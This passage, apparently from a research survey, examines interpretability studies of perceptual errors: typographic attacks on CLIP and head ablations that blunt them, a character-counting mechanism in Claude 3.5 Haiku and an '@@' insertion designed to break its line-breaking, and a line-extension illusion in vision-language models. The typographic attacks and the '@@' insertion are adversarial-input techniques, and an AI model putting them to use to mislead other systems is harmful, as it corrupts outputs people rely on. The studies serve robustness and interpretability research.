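| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.90; 78.64 | 80.84 | 85.06; 84.72 |

Accuracy on images with the word blurred gives a rough estimate of how well each model can do when the word is unreadable but still covers part of the picture. By that standard, switching off the heads recovers between 67 percent (ViT-G) and 92 percent (ViT-B) of the accuracy lost to reading the word. Switching off the heads when the word was already blurred changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so the heads matter for this task almost only when there is a word to read.

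The heads were chosen for their effect on ImageNet-100, so images from elsewhere are a stricter test. Switching off the heads raised accuracy by 9.4 to 31.1 points on three collections of typographic attacks, many of them photographs with words on sticky notes. In a medical version of CLIP, added text cut accuracy on a set of melanoma images from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and switching off heads chosen for that model raised it to 81.4 percent.

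Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence gradually. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α between 0 and 1 and scaled its attention to the image to add up to 1 − α. Raising α weakened the attacks and lowering it strengthened them. Together with the ablation, this is good evidence that these heads carry much of the signal that produces the wrong answer.

### Two correct signals, wrongly weighted

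CLIP can make this error even when it represents everything in the picture correctly. Suppose the image vector represents a pictured apple with strength 0.5 and the written word "iPod" with strength 0.7. The caption for "apple" then scores 0.5 and the caption for "iPod" scores 0.7, so CLIP classifies the image as "iPod". Reducing the word's strength to 0.2 changes the answer to "apple".

A defence that leaves the image vector unchanged supports this account. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) adds a learned token to the captions without changing CLIP itself. When Hufe and colleagues tested it on ViT-L, it raised accuracy on one of the sticky-note collections from 50.6 to 82.8 percent, while switching off heads raised it to 60.6 percent. It must therefore still have been possible to identify the object from the image vector in many of the pictures that CLIP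 had misclassified. Switching off heads worked better on the other two collections.

Changing the written word changes the wrong answer, as it would in a stimulus-driven error. But CLIP represents the evidence correctly and has learned to weight it wrongly, which makes the error closer to an inferential one. It differs from a late judgement because the weighting happens inside the vision encoder, and from a recall error because the model doesn't need to have seen the picture before.

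Whether the weighting is a fault also depends on the task. Captions often repeat words in a picture, so weighting those words heavily probably helped CLIP during training. Without the question, an encoder can't determine whether the object or the word will matter. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the encoder a written instruction along with the image, and reports that an instruction to ignore the text makes the encoder more robust to these attacks.

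Switching off the heads does not offer this flexibility, and it makes the models worse at reading. When they had to read words in photographs and choose from a short list of answers, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent and ViT-H's from 63.5 to 51.3 percent. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where misleading text is a greater risk than the loss of reading ability.

### What the heads pass on

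High attention to a word doesn't show that a head passes the word on, as Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, point out. They score heads by what they transmit. For a chosen feature of a head's output, the contribution of token j is

aⱼ · (gⱼ − F)

where aⱼ is the attention to the token, gⱼ is how strongly the token's content expresses the feature, and F is the attention-weighted average of g over all tokens. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text token and a background token. If their g values are 2 and 0, F is 1 and the text token contributes 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If both values are 1, the text contributes nothing, although the attention is the same.

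Liu and colleagues chose heads from the last fifth of each network and compared them with 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. On photographs to which an image editor had added signs and other text, switching off one selection of heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points, depending on the model. Switching off the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, and lowered accuracy more on ordinary photographs. In ViT-bigG, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen set.

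They also replaced the words used for scoring with scrambled letter shapes. The heads kept almost the same ranking in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H (0.79). The selected heads therefore seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, and other parts of the network may identify the word. In ViT-B, a ranking based on a blank border in place of the text predicted the heads' effects about as well as one based on real words. Some of ViT-B's "text" heads may therefore attend to the edges of the image. Text in a fixed place creates the same problem for Hufe and colleagues' score.

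### Other routes for the word

Liu and colleagues reran the *Dyslexify* code with less data for choosing attention heads. Accuracy under attack again rose in all five models, but the averages on the three datasets were 1 to 7 points below the published ones. The largest gap was for ViT-H on one dataset, where accuracy was 53.9 percent instead of the published 72.2. The benefit is reproducible, but its size depends on which heads the search finds.

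The original search may also have missed some heads. Hufe and colleagues count 288 heads in the 24 layers of ViT-L, or 12 per layer. Their totals for the other models also work out to 12 per layer, but the larger models have 16. Either the totals are wrong or the search left out a quarter of the heads in those models.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, used a similar score without training a separate network to find features. They measured how often the model still answered with the written word as they switched off attention heads. For ViT-H on one collection, the rate fell from 42.0 percent in the intact model to 27.1 percent with 4 heads switched off, 15.4 percent with 15 and 14.0 percent with 24. A few heads account for much of the effect, but switching off the last nine lowered the rate by only 1.4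 percentage points.

The remaining errors could come from heads outside the last fifth of the network, the only part this search covered. In ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues' highest-scoring head is in layer 6 of 12. Yet the two methods reach almost the same accuracy for ViT-B on that collection, 68.3 and 68.7 percent. The early and late heads may form one chain, so that blocking either end would be enough, or they may be separate routes. Switching off both sets together would help distinguish these possibilities, because the gains should add up only if the routes are separate. The word could also reach the class token from the image tokens, which still contain it after the ablation and from which any remaining head can copy it.

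### Smaller effects in vision-language models

The image tokens matter even more in a VLM, which usually passes them to the language model and may have no class token. Hufe and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. In *Towards Robustness*, Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' output to zero for every token and tested the models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text.

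Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in three sizes of Qwen3-VL, by 1.5 and 1.7 in two sizes of Gemma 3, and by at most 0.2 in two sizes of InternVL3.5. The abstract of *Label-Free Localization* calls the gains substantial, but in one of the paper's comparisons, a random set of heads from the same layers did as well as the selected ones on the easy and medium questions. On the hard questions, the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their selection is better than a random one in VLMs.

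In InternVL3.5, two independent runs of the method also chose largely different heads in the deepest layer they selected from. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the encoder has no localised circuit for text. The method could also have missed one, or the word may override the object only in the language model, which can read it from the tokens over the label. Activation patching could distinguish the last possibility from the other two by replacing only the tokens over the label with those from the same photograph without a label. If the wrong answer persisted, the encoder must already have spread information about the word to other tokens. If it disappeared, the language model was probably reading the word from the tokens over the label.

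## Errors in a language model's count of characters on a line

A model that processes only text can also misjudge a length. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines that break before a fixed width, and a language model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives one number for each token (a word or part of a word), and these numbers don't indicate how many characters a token has or where the margin is.

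Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, treat line breaking as a perceptual task because the model has to estimate a visual property of the text from input that doesn't contain it directly. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic, makes this estimate, then used their findings to design text that disrupts it.

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the earlier lines of a passage imply a limit of 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it takes 9 characters and would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a newline (the character that ends a line). If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

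### Counting characters from tokens

Five attention heads in the first layer compute most of the initial count. At the start of a line, each head attends to the preceding newline, then shifts its attention to recent tokens as the line continues. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains so far. The head converts this to characters at about four per token and adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

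One head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over as many as eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 16 characters, or four tokens of about four characters each. Once the newline is out of range, the line must have at least 12 tokens, and the output favours about 48 characters. Other heads switch at different points, so the sum of the heads' outputs is more precise than any single output. Together, the five heads account for 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 percent.

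After the second layer, probes that choose among the counts from 1 to 150 are still typically off by about five characters. This estimate is too coarse for the aluminum example, which depends on a single character. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers.

### Why the count lies on a curve

A linear probe after the second layer accounts for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the count in a more complicated way than along a single direction. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder and found ten features that each respond to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors in vision networks, which each cover a range of angles.

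The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95 percent of the variation among them. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface like this a manifold.

A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It can keep 150 counts distinguishable without using very large activations for the high ones, and it lets an attention head compare two lengths. A head scores an earlier token by a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If each length were a single number, a line with 42 characters would score 42 × 50 = 2,100 against a width of 50 and 42 × 100 = 4,200 against a width of 100, so the score would be higher for the emptier line.

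When the character count and the line width are points on a circle, their dot product is highest when the two are equal. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and each character moves a point 2 degrees around it. The dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the two points. If the attention head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the dot product peaks when exactly five characters remain on the line. For a width of 50, the dot product after this rotation is 0.34 at a count of 10 and 1 at a count of 45.

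At a count of 42 the score is already 0.99, so one slow circle can't separate neighbouring counts well. A second circle that turns five times as fast would give 0.87 there. The fast circle repeats every 36 characters, but the slow one distinguishes counts that are 36 apart. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is only approximately a combination of circles. Such combinations capture at most 10 percent less of its variation than the best set of the same number of directions.

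### From the room left to the next word

The model represents the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it. As the current line fills, several "boundary heads" compare its character count with that width. Each head's weights rotate the count to line up with a slightly larger width, as in the circle example, and the head then attends strongly to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues don't establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width, or an average that favours recent lines.

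Boundary heads tend to occur in groups of about three, and each head in a group has a different offset. A single head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The other heads' outputs change most over different ranges, so the sum of the group's outputs separates all the values.

The model still has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. About 90 percent of the way through the network, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions. Their sum therefore preserves both, and a flat boundary can separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. When 8 characters remain, "aluminum", which needs 9, falls on the newline side of the boundary, while "tin", which needs 4, falls on the other. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't 91 percent of the time. Some of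 the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

### Changing the count without changing the text

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find this mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The sparse features helped them identify the right quantities, which they could then test.

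An ablation removed the directions in one early layer that carry the character count, and a control removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count directions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

They also changed the count in the aluminum example by a form of activation patching:

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the original activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42, and μ_c is the average at some other count c. The researchers made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens. It altered whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six directions of the curve. The same substitution worked for the number of characters remaining. The model therefore uses both quantities, although the researchers report the substitutions for only one passage.

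### An illusion designed from the mechanism

The next experiment altered the text rather than the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some counting heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the string @@ instead. In a diff, @@ marks off line numbers at the start of a line, so it can be useful to start counting somewhere other than the newline.

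The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminum passage, where it has no meaning, without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to @@ as well as the previous newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. In the original passage, it had given the newline a probability of 0.79.

Any meaningless insertion might confuse a model, so the researchers tested 180 two-character strings in the same two positions, half of which repeated one character. Most strings moderately reduced the newline's probability but left it as the most likely token, and repeated characters had no clearly different effect from mixed ones. A few strings were much more disruptive, and most of these were related to code or to marks that separate pieces of text, including >>, }}, || and @@. Insertions that drew more attention away from the usual newline tended to affect the prediction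 more.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting @@ into one of them changed the answer, whichever order the choices came in. The effect depended on where @@ appeared. If the text after it was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as shorter. This counts against a simpler explanation of the results above, that strings from code may make the passage look like a program. Lines in programs often don't break at a fixed width, so the model could predict fewer line breaks while counting correctly.

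The model's errors depend on where @@ falls in the line, as expected if it counts characters only from @@. If a 40-character line containing @@ is compared with a 20-character line, the 40-character line should seem shorter when 15 characters follow @@, but the 20-character line should seem shorter when 30 do. A general impression that the text is code would not explain this dependence on position.

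The link between attention and the error is only a correlation. A direct test would be to stop the affected heads from attending to @@, leave the string in place, and check whether the model predicts the newline again. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the character count or the line width is wrong. The altered attention patterns start at newlines, where the model represents the widths of finished lines, so the insertion may reduce the estimated width rather than the current count. A count that is too low could prevent a line break by making "aluminum" seem to fit, and a width far below the count could prevent one because the boundary heads may not find a match. Applying the existing probes for count and width to the altered passage would help distinguish these errors.

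### A learned cue in the wrong place

The error is stimulus-driven, since it follows the inserted string and, in the explicit comparison, depends on the string's position. The model is probably not recalling an answer, because a passage about aluminium with a stray @@ is not a famous figure with a standard answer.

The attention heads presumably learned their response to @@ from git diffs in the training data. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model misapplies a learned prior about what the string means. This resembles Gregory's account of the Müller-Lyer illusion as a misapplied rule about perspective. If the length is already wrong when the model compares it with the next word, the prior affects perception rather than a later judgement.

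Researchers who studied the Müller-Lyer and Kanizsa figures started with a human illusion and looked for it in a network, but Gurnee and colleagues took the unusual approach of starting with a mechanism and deriving a stimulus that should disrupt it. Success with this approach is better evidence for the mechanism, because a wrong account would be less likely to lead to a stimulus that works. However, they predicted only that @@ should interfere with line breaking, not how many characters the estimate would shift by, and they found the other disruptive strings by testing 180 strings.

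"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" calls the parallels with human illusions suggestive but doesn't claim a direct analogy. In both cases, context changes the estimate of a length that has stayed the same, possibly because of a cue that is useful elsewhere. But people don't share the model's illusion, since a line containing @@ doesn't look shorter to them.

Zeman and colleagues could express the Müller-Lyer error in pixels, but the effect of @@ on line breaking is a change in probability. That change could reflect a shifted estimate of the character count or just a less certain one. Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying the length of the next word and finding the length at which the word and a newline are equally likely. If @@ changed that length by ten characters, the size of the illusion would be ten characters.

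### The count in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. It measured how often models predicted the line breaks correctly and how well a linear probe could read the character count from each layer. The table shows the accuracy at line breaks, the layer where the probe did best, and the share of variation in the count (R²) that the probe explained at that layer.

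| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7% across four sizes | 6 | 0.363 |

The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 percent of the line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, especially how much wrapped text they contain. The probe read the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicted far fewer line breaks, so it may encode the count without using it well.

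In the stronger models, the average activations again followed a smooth curve, mostly within three directions. But the count was never most readable in the first two layers, where Claude 3.5 Haiku already has a good estimate, so layer numbers from one model don't apply to another. These results are correlations, since T-Tech didn't change any activations.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve, shaped roughly like a helix, at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Ablating the three directions that contain the curve sharply increased line-breaking error at every width they tested, while ablating three random directions had little or no effect.

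Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its activations at layer 5 closer to a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. The improved helix alone seems to explain little of this reduction, because when they copied only the helix into the original model, the error fell just to 12.9. Copying activations from later layers recovered much of the improvement. The training must have changed something besides the helix, so a representation can be necessary for a task without being the main source of the model's errors in it.

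Language models also compare a position with a target length in tasks other than line breaking. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the end of the sentence approached, each over a different range. Their weights align the current position with the target length on matching curves, much as the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do.

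The model can also infer a target length that isn't stated in the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by the start of a third. They replaced the activations at the first two strings' closing marks with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The activations at the closing marks therefore encode the target length, as those at newlines do in wrapped text.

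None of these three studies tested the @@ illusion, so the evidence for it still comes from one model. Researchers could look for a similar error in Llama by adding an extra closing mark in the middle of an earlier string. If the model treats that string as two short ones, it should end the next string too soon.

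## A line extended to the wrong dot by a vision-language model

The Watanabe Illusion is a drawing with a short slanted line inside a circle at the lower left and a column of 11 evenly spaced dots along the right edge. The line rises at 23.5 degrees and would hit the top dot if extended, but most people think it would hit a dot several places lower. The effect is probably related to one that Bouma and Andriessen described in 1968, in which people judge a nearly horizontal line to be closer to horizontal than it is. This would make the line in the drawing seem to point to a lower dot.

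Watanabe and colleagues showed the drawing to people and to five VLMs, then traced the error through one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose weights are public. They conclude that its vision encoder represents the line's direction accurately and that late layers of its language model replace the correct dot with a wrong one. If so, the error is inferential. Other studies also find that VLMs fail to use information in their encoders, but this experiment's design does not rule out simpler explanations.

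### Scores on the Illusion Index

Everyone answered two questions. Q₁ asked which dot the line would hit, counting from the top, and Q₂ asked the same, counting from the bottom. The Illusion Index combines the two errors:

II = ((Q₁ − 1) + (11 − Q₂)) / 2

For example, the fourth dot from the top is also the eighth from the bottom. Someone who chose it both times would score ((4 − 1) + (11 − 8)) / 2 = 3. The top dot scores 0 and the bottom dot scores 10.

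The table shows average answers from 131 people and from about 60 trials with each model.

| Respondent | From the top (Q₁) | From the bottom (Q₂) | Illusion Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
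| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

Only 6 of the 131 people chose the top dot when counting from the top, and the models did so in 2 of 299 trials. Watanabe and colleagues emphasise that all five models erred in the same direction as people. But the correct dot is at the end of the column, so any error must be in that direction.

A respondent that ignored the line would also get an index near 5. Random guesses average 5. A model that answers both questions with the same number n, such as the middle dot's, scores ((n − 1) + (11 − n)) / 2 = 5 for any n.

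Three of the five models scored close to 5, and they seem to have given a habitual number whether counting from the top or the bottom. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers averaged a little over 5 from either end, although the fifth dot from the top is the seventh from the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged about 4 from either end, but the fourth dot from the top and the fourth from the bottom are four places apart. Watanabe and colleagues note that both Qwen models, like people, made larger errors when counting from the bottom. Always answering "5" would also produce this asymmetry, with an error of 4 from the top and 6 from the bottom.

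The human answers fit an illusion better. Their medians were the fourth dot from the top and the seventh from the bottom, which are neighbours. Gemini's two averages both correspond to about the seventh dot from the top, and GPT-5.5 Instant's to dots between the eighth and the tenth. Both models chose dots below the middle, as if the line were much flatter than it is, but a model that picked a dot roughly level with the circle would do the same. Outside researchers can't inspect either model's activations, so the internal analysis concerns another model, whose answers are among the easiest to explain without an illusion.

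In one demonstration that did not use numbers, Watanabe and colleagues asked ChatGPT's image generator to add a star to the dot that the line would hit, and it put the star near the sixth dot. This is evidence against the error coming from a preference for a particular numeral, but it is a single image, and the sixth dot is the middle of the column.

The researchers also checked for recall by asking four VLMs to name the drawing, and none did in 80 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions every time, so their failure here suggests that they don't know the figure. The test provides little evidence about Qwen2.5-VL-32B, because it named the classic illusions in only 4 of 60 trials. Recall is still unlikely for that model, because the drawing is obscure and the one earlier paper that shows it appeared after the model's release.

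### The angle in the vision encoder

Watanabe and colleagues made 68 related drawings, four versions at each of 17 line angles, to find out what the encoder represents. Linear probes recovered the angle from the encoder's last block with an R² of 0.985 and an average error of 2.23 degrees. The result was almost the same at the merger, which connects the encoder to the language model. Across the full width of the picture, an error of 2.23 degrees would move the end of the line by about 25 pixels, roughly the gap between two dots.

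Other probes estimated the dot number directly, with an average error of 0.61 to 0.71 dots. The model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots from the top and 5.60 from the bottom, six to eight times as much.

That ratio compares different things, because the probe's error is an average over 68 drawings, while the model's error comes from one drawing with the correct answer at the end of the column. The researchers tested the probe on each drawing after fitting it to the other 67, three of which had the same angle as the test drawing. Fitting the probe without any of the four drawings at that angle would be a stricter test.

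The probes also lack a baseline. A line's angle may be easy to recover from the raw pixels, and a good score would then be weak evidence about the encoder. *CueClash* (2026) includes such a control in a study of depth. A probe recovered depth from the merger of Qwen3-VL-4B with an R² of 0.86, but the same kind of readout did nearly as well when given only the objects' exact positions and sizes in the picture. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses a different baseline, retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers.

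Even if the encoder represents the line's angle accurately, some part of the system still has to extend the line to the right edge and count the dots. The dot number follows from the angle by simple geometry, so a probe trained on the correct dots can learn to compute one from the other. The encoder may therefore represent the line's direction without representing which dot it reaches. In that case, the language model could make the error while extending the line, and there would be no correct answer for later layers to overwrite.

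### The digit "1" in the middle layers

The evidence for overwriting comes from the logit lens. Watanabe and colleagues started the model's answer with one of four phrases, then read the probability of each digit from 1 to 9 as the next token at all 64 layers of the language model.

| Start of the answer | Leading digit around layers 35 to 45 | Probabilities at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 1 | 5: 0.29; 1: 0.04 |
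| "The line would hit dot number" | 1 | 4 and 5: 0.19 each; 1: 0.09 |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 1 | 1: 0.94 |
| "The number five is the" | 5 | 5: 0.86 |

In the first three cases, "1" reached a probability of about 0.4 to 0.5 in the middle layers. It remained likely in the later layers only when the phrase mentioned the topmost dot. The researchers infer that the model finds the correct dot, but that a request for a visual judgement causes late layers to replace it.

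However, "1" could lead for reasons unrelated to the line. It is a natural default for a position in a list, and the model might start from it and move to a more specific number later. Qwen's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so "1" is also the first token of "10" and "11". The phrase about the topmost dot should produce "1" whatever the image shows, and the phrase about the number five contains its own answer, so neither control tests whether the digit came from the picture. Ten trials per phrase add little evidence, because repeating the same image and text should give essentially the same activations.

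A drawing whose line points to the third dot would test the claim directly. If "3" ranked highest in the middle layers, the digit would come from the line. If "1" still ranked highest, we would have no evidence that the model had found the correct dot.

Watanabe and colleagues didn't change any activations, so they haven't shown that the early "1" influences the answer. The late switch to another digit is not specific to illusions, since ordinary answers also depended on the late layers in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

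### Eight prompts and 390 preambles

The researchers next tried to remove the error by changing the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered each of eight versions 20 times, counting from the top.

| Addition to the question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.45 |
| The name "Watanabe Illusion" | 5.35 |
| A statement that the image contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
| An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use only pixel-level geometry | 5.20 |
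| A hint that such lines typically hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| A request to describe the line's slope first | 5.10 |
| The correct answer, with a request for an independent estimate | 1.35 |
| An irrelevant remark about listening to music in a library | 5.55 |

Only the hint and the correct answer made a clear difference. Watanabe and colleagues compare this with people, who still see an illusion after learning that it is one. But a model that answered "5" out of habit would also keep doing so after a warning about illusions, and the model may have moved to "1" simply by repeating the answer in the prompt. With 20 trials per version, the experiment could easily miss a shift of half a dot.

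All eight prompts also began with an instruction to answer from "visual impression alone", without measuring tools. The instruction to use pixel-level geometry therefore partly contradicted the sentence before it, and no version asked for the physical fact without that opening.

In a larger test, the researchers added 390 short preambles that described an observer, such as a poet or a savanna hunter, or a setting, such as dense fog. The average answer was 5.52 without a preamble and between 5.52 and 5.83 with one in the user's message. It rose to between 6.20 and 6.40 when the preamble was in the system message, which gives a model its general instructions. The paper's abstract says that the preambles left the centre of the responses unchanged, but the system-message preambles moved the average almost one place further from the correct dot. Neutral preambles about everyday activities had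 as large an effect as the others, so the content hardly mattered.

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn human biases from training data in which people describe what they see. This would explain how a model could share a human bias on an unfamiliar figure. But they offer no direct evidence, and few captions are likely to mention where an unfinished line would end.

### Encoders that outperform their own models

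*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) offers better support for the claim that a VLM's encoder holds information missing from the VLM's answers. The researchers compared four vision encoders with VLMs built on them, using six visual tasks. In the matching tasks, one photograph had a marked point and another had four candidates labelled A to D. The researchers read the encoder directly by choosing the candidate whose vector was most similar to the vector at the marked point. For depth, they trained a decoder instead. They asked the VLMs the same questions in words, once with the picture and once with a blank image.

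The table shows percentages correct for two of the encoders.

| Task | DINOv2 encoder | VLM with DINOv2 | Same VLM, blank image | CLIP encoder | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Same point in two pictures of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
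| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Which picture has a similar art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
| Which picture shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

The encoders did better than the VLMs on every task, and the VLMs often did no better with the picture than without it. The VLMs also chose letters in a similar pattern with and without the picture, which suggests that the language model's bias toward certain letters determined many of the answers.

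To find the cause, Fu and colleagues applied the same readouts to image tokens throughout the connector and the language model. The readouts mostly kept working, so the information had not disappeared on the way. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt brought only small gains, which is evidence against poor wording as the main cause. They then trained the encoder, the connector or the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks and brought its distribution of answers much closer to the correct one. The training also increased attention to the marked points and letters in one layer.

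This is stronger evidence than the dot study's comparison, because it covers many images and the training experiment changes one component at a time. But the main models were unusual. Fu and colleagues took them from another research group, which had trained only the connector, so the language model had never learned to work with images. The drops were similar in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers had trained the components together.

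Some VLM scores are also well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Part of the failure may therefore come from the answer format, for example when a reply doesn't clearly name one of the letters.

The readouts for the matching tasks also had an advantage. The researchers gave them the coordinates of the marked points, whereas a VLM has to find the marks in the picture and connect each one to its letter before comparing them.

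### Where newer models lose the match

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how much this advantage matters by comparing two probes on six newer models. One probe receives the image tokens at the marked locations. The other receives only the activations at the position where the model produces its answer, so it gets no help in finding the marks.

In one task, Qwen3-VL-8B had to match a squiggle to an exact copy in a second image. The model was right 41 percent of the time, the probe at the answer position 64 percent, and the readout at the marked locations 100 percent. The readout's score is little evidence about the model, since the two shapes have identical pixels and the readout was already nearly as accurate at the encoder's output. By this measure, most of the gap between the readout's accuracy and the model's came from giving the readout the correct locations.

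Zhang found no correct answer hidden at the answer position when the images were photographs. For points in the same scene, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 77.0 percent correctly and the answer-position probe scored 80.4 percent. For matching parts of different objects, they scored 43.8 and 43.3 percent. The readout at the marked locations did 16 points better than that probe on matching parts, so the image tokens contained information that never reached the answer. This supports Fu and colleagues' main finding, but it places the loss at the step where the model compares the two images, before it chooses an answer.

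Zhang also tested whether the models used the information the probe found. Removing or amplifying the probe's directions at the answer position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Zhang then added a direction that the model's output step decodes as a different letter. The answer switched to that letter in only 3 to 4 percent of the squiggle questions and 10 to 19 percent of the questions about points in the same scene. The early "1" in Qwen2.5-VL-32B may have just as little effect on its answer.

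Changing attention had a much larger effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang identified 32 heads that let tokens from the second image draw on the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on squiggles and 32 on points in the same scene. Doing the same to comparable sets of other heads lowered it by less than 4. Training only how the chosen heads direct their attention raised accuracy on matching parts from 43.0 to 71.2 percent. But training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads.

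Newer models also do better on the problem that Fu and colleagues measured. Their four main VLMs scored between 17 and 29 percent on the public test they used for points in the same scene. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.9 percent in Zhang's tests, although the prompts differed.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that VLMs leave visual information unused:

- **Share of errors:** Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used probes for properties such as colour, material and shape. They estimate that the models had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent.
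- **Changes with depth:** *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* reports that information about matching points rises sharply after the first third of the language model and then declines, so some of it may become harder to read before the last layer.
- **Highlighting evidence:** Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in deep layers to find the relevant part of an image and masked the rest. Accuracy rose in several model families without further training.

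Takishita and colleagues found that the language model can also make up for a weak encoder. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, which tested altered versions of classic illusions, reaches a different conclusion about Qwen models.

### Default answers about slant

*Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the dot study. It also asked VLMs for a number that depends on an angle. The models saw pictures of two dotted surfaces meeting at a fold and estimated how steeply the surfaces slanted. People make systematic errors on this task. With regular dots, they judge the slant to be about 0.56 of its true value, but their estimates still rise as the slant increases.

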